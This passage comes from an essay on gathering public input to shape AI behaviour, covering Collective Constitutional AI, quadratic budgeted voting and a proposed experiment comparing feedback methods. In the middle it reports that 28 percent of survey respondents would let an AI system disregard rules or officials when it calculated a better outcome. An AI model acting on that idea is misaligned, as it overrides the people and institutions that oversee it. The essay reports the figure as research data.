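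Participants enjoyed the process and mostly expected the researchers to use their contributions properly. Some doubted that developers would act on the results, citing commercial pressure and lack of time. None of the reported results came from a model retrained on the votes, so those doubts remain untested.

### Training on public input without a budget

Collective Constitutional AI trained a model on principles drawn from public input. Participants had no voting budget and could agree with, disagree with or pass on one another's statements. The model's lower bias is good evidence that changing the principles can change a model, but it doesn't show whether the participants preferred the result.

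A budget could have changed which principles reached the final list. If all 75 had been on one ballot, a group with more than about 10 percent of the voters could have put all its credits on one principle and outvoted opponents who spread theirs evenly. But the quadratic surveys had only ten proposals, and people faced with 75 principles might have concentrated on a few familiar ones.

Later projects have continued to collect opinions without budgets. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that organisations including Meta, Cohere and the UK and US AI safety institutes have used to test assumptions and plan evaluations. Twenty-eight percent of respondents were willing to let an AI system disregard existing rules or officials if it calculated that doing so would produce a better result. Such figures help researchers find disagreements,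 but they don't show how much either side would give up to get its way.

The two newer experiments, one by Ali and colleagues and one on sortition, did train models on the judgements of fairly broad groups. But neither let participants move influence from one question to another or asked them to choose between the finished models.

### The missing experiment

Together, these studies cover parts of the path from a budget to a better model. Quadratic votes can predict political behaviour, and public principles can change a language model. The steps between them remain untested:

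- **Spending credits on model behaviour.** People have compared gun control with the minimum wage, but not medical warnings with a warmer tone across a shared budget. They may have weaker or less stable preferences about a chatbot than about political issues.
- **Voting honestly when the result matters.** A survey respondent can't change the result by misreporting, because the survey decides nothing. A rater whose credits shape a model has more reason to feign indifference or trade votes.
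- **Generalising to new prompts.** A reward model trained on budgeted votes would have to predict how the same people would spend credits on questions they haven't seen. Training on unbudgeted amounts produced only modest gains on real human data.
- **Serving the people who cast the votes.** Minority raters might win a vote on caution and still dislike the finished model, for example if it adds warnings to the wrong answers.

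A direct test would have the same raters provide ordinary comparisons, strength ratings without a budget, and budgeted votes on a short list of questions. The developer would train three models that differed only in this feedback, then let the raters choose between them without knowing which was which. The model trained on unbudgeted ratings is needed to tell whether an improvement came from the budget or just from asking how much people cared.

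If minority raters preferred the budgeted model 55 percent of the time, the test would need about 800 independent judgements from them to have a good chance of distinguishing that from an even split. The developer would also need information from outside the vote about what is at stake for these raters, such as whether they take medicines with dangerous interactions. Without it, equal budgets would again hide the difference between a group that needs the warnings and a group that only prefers them.
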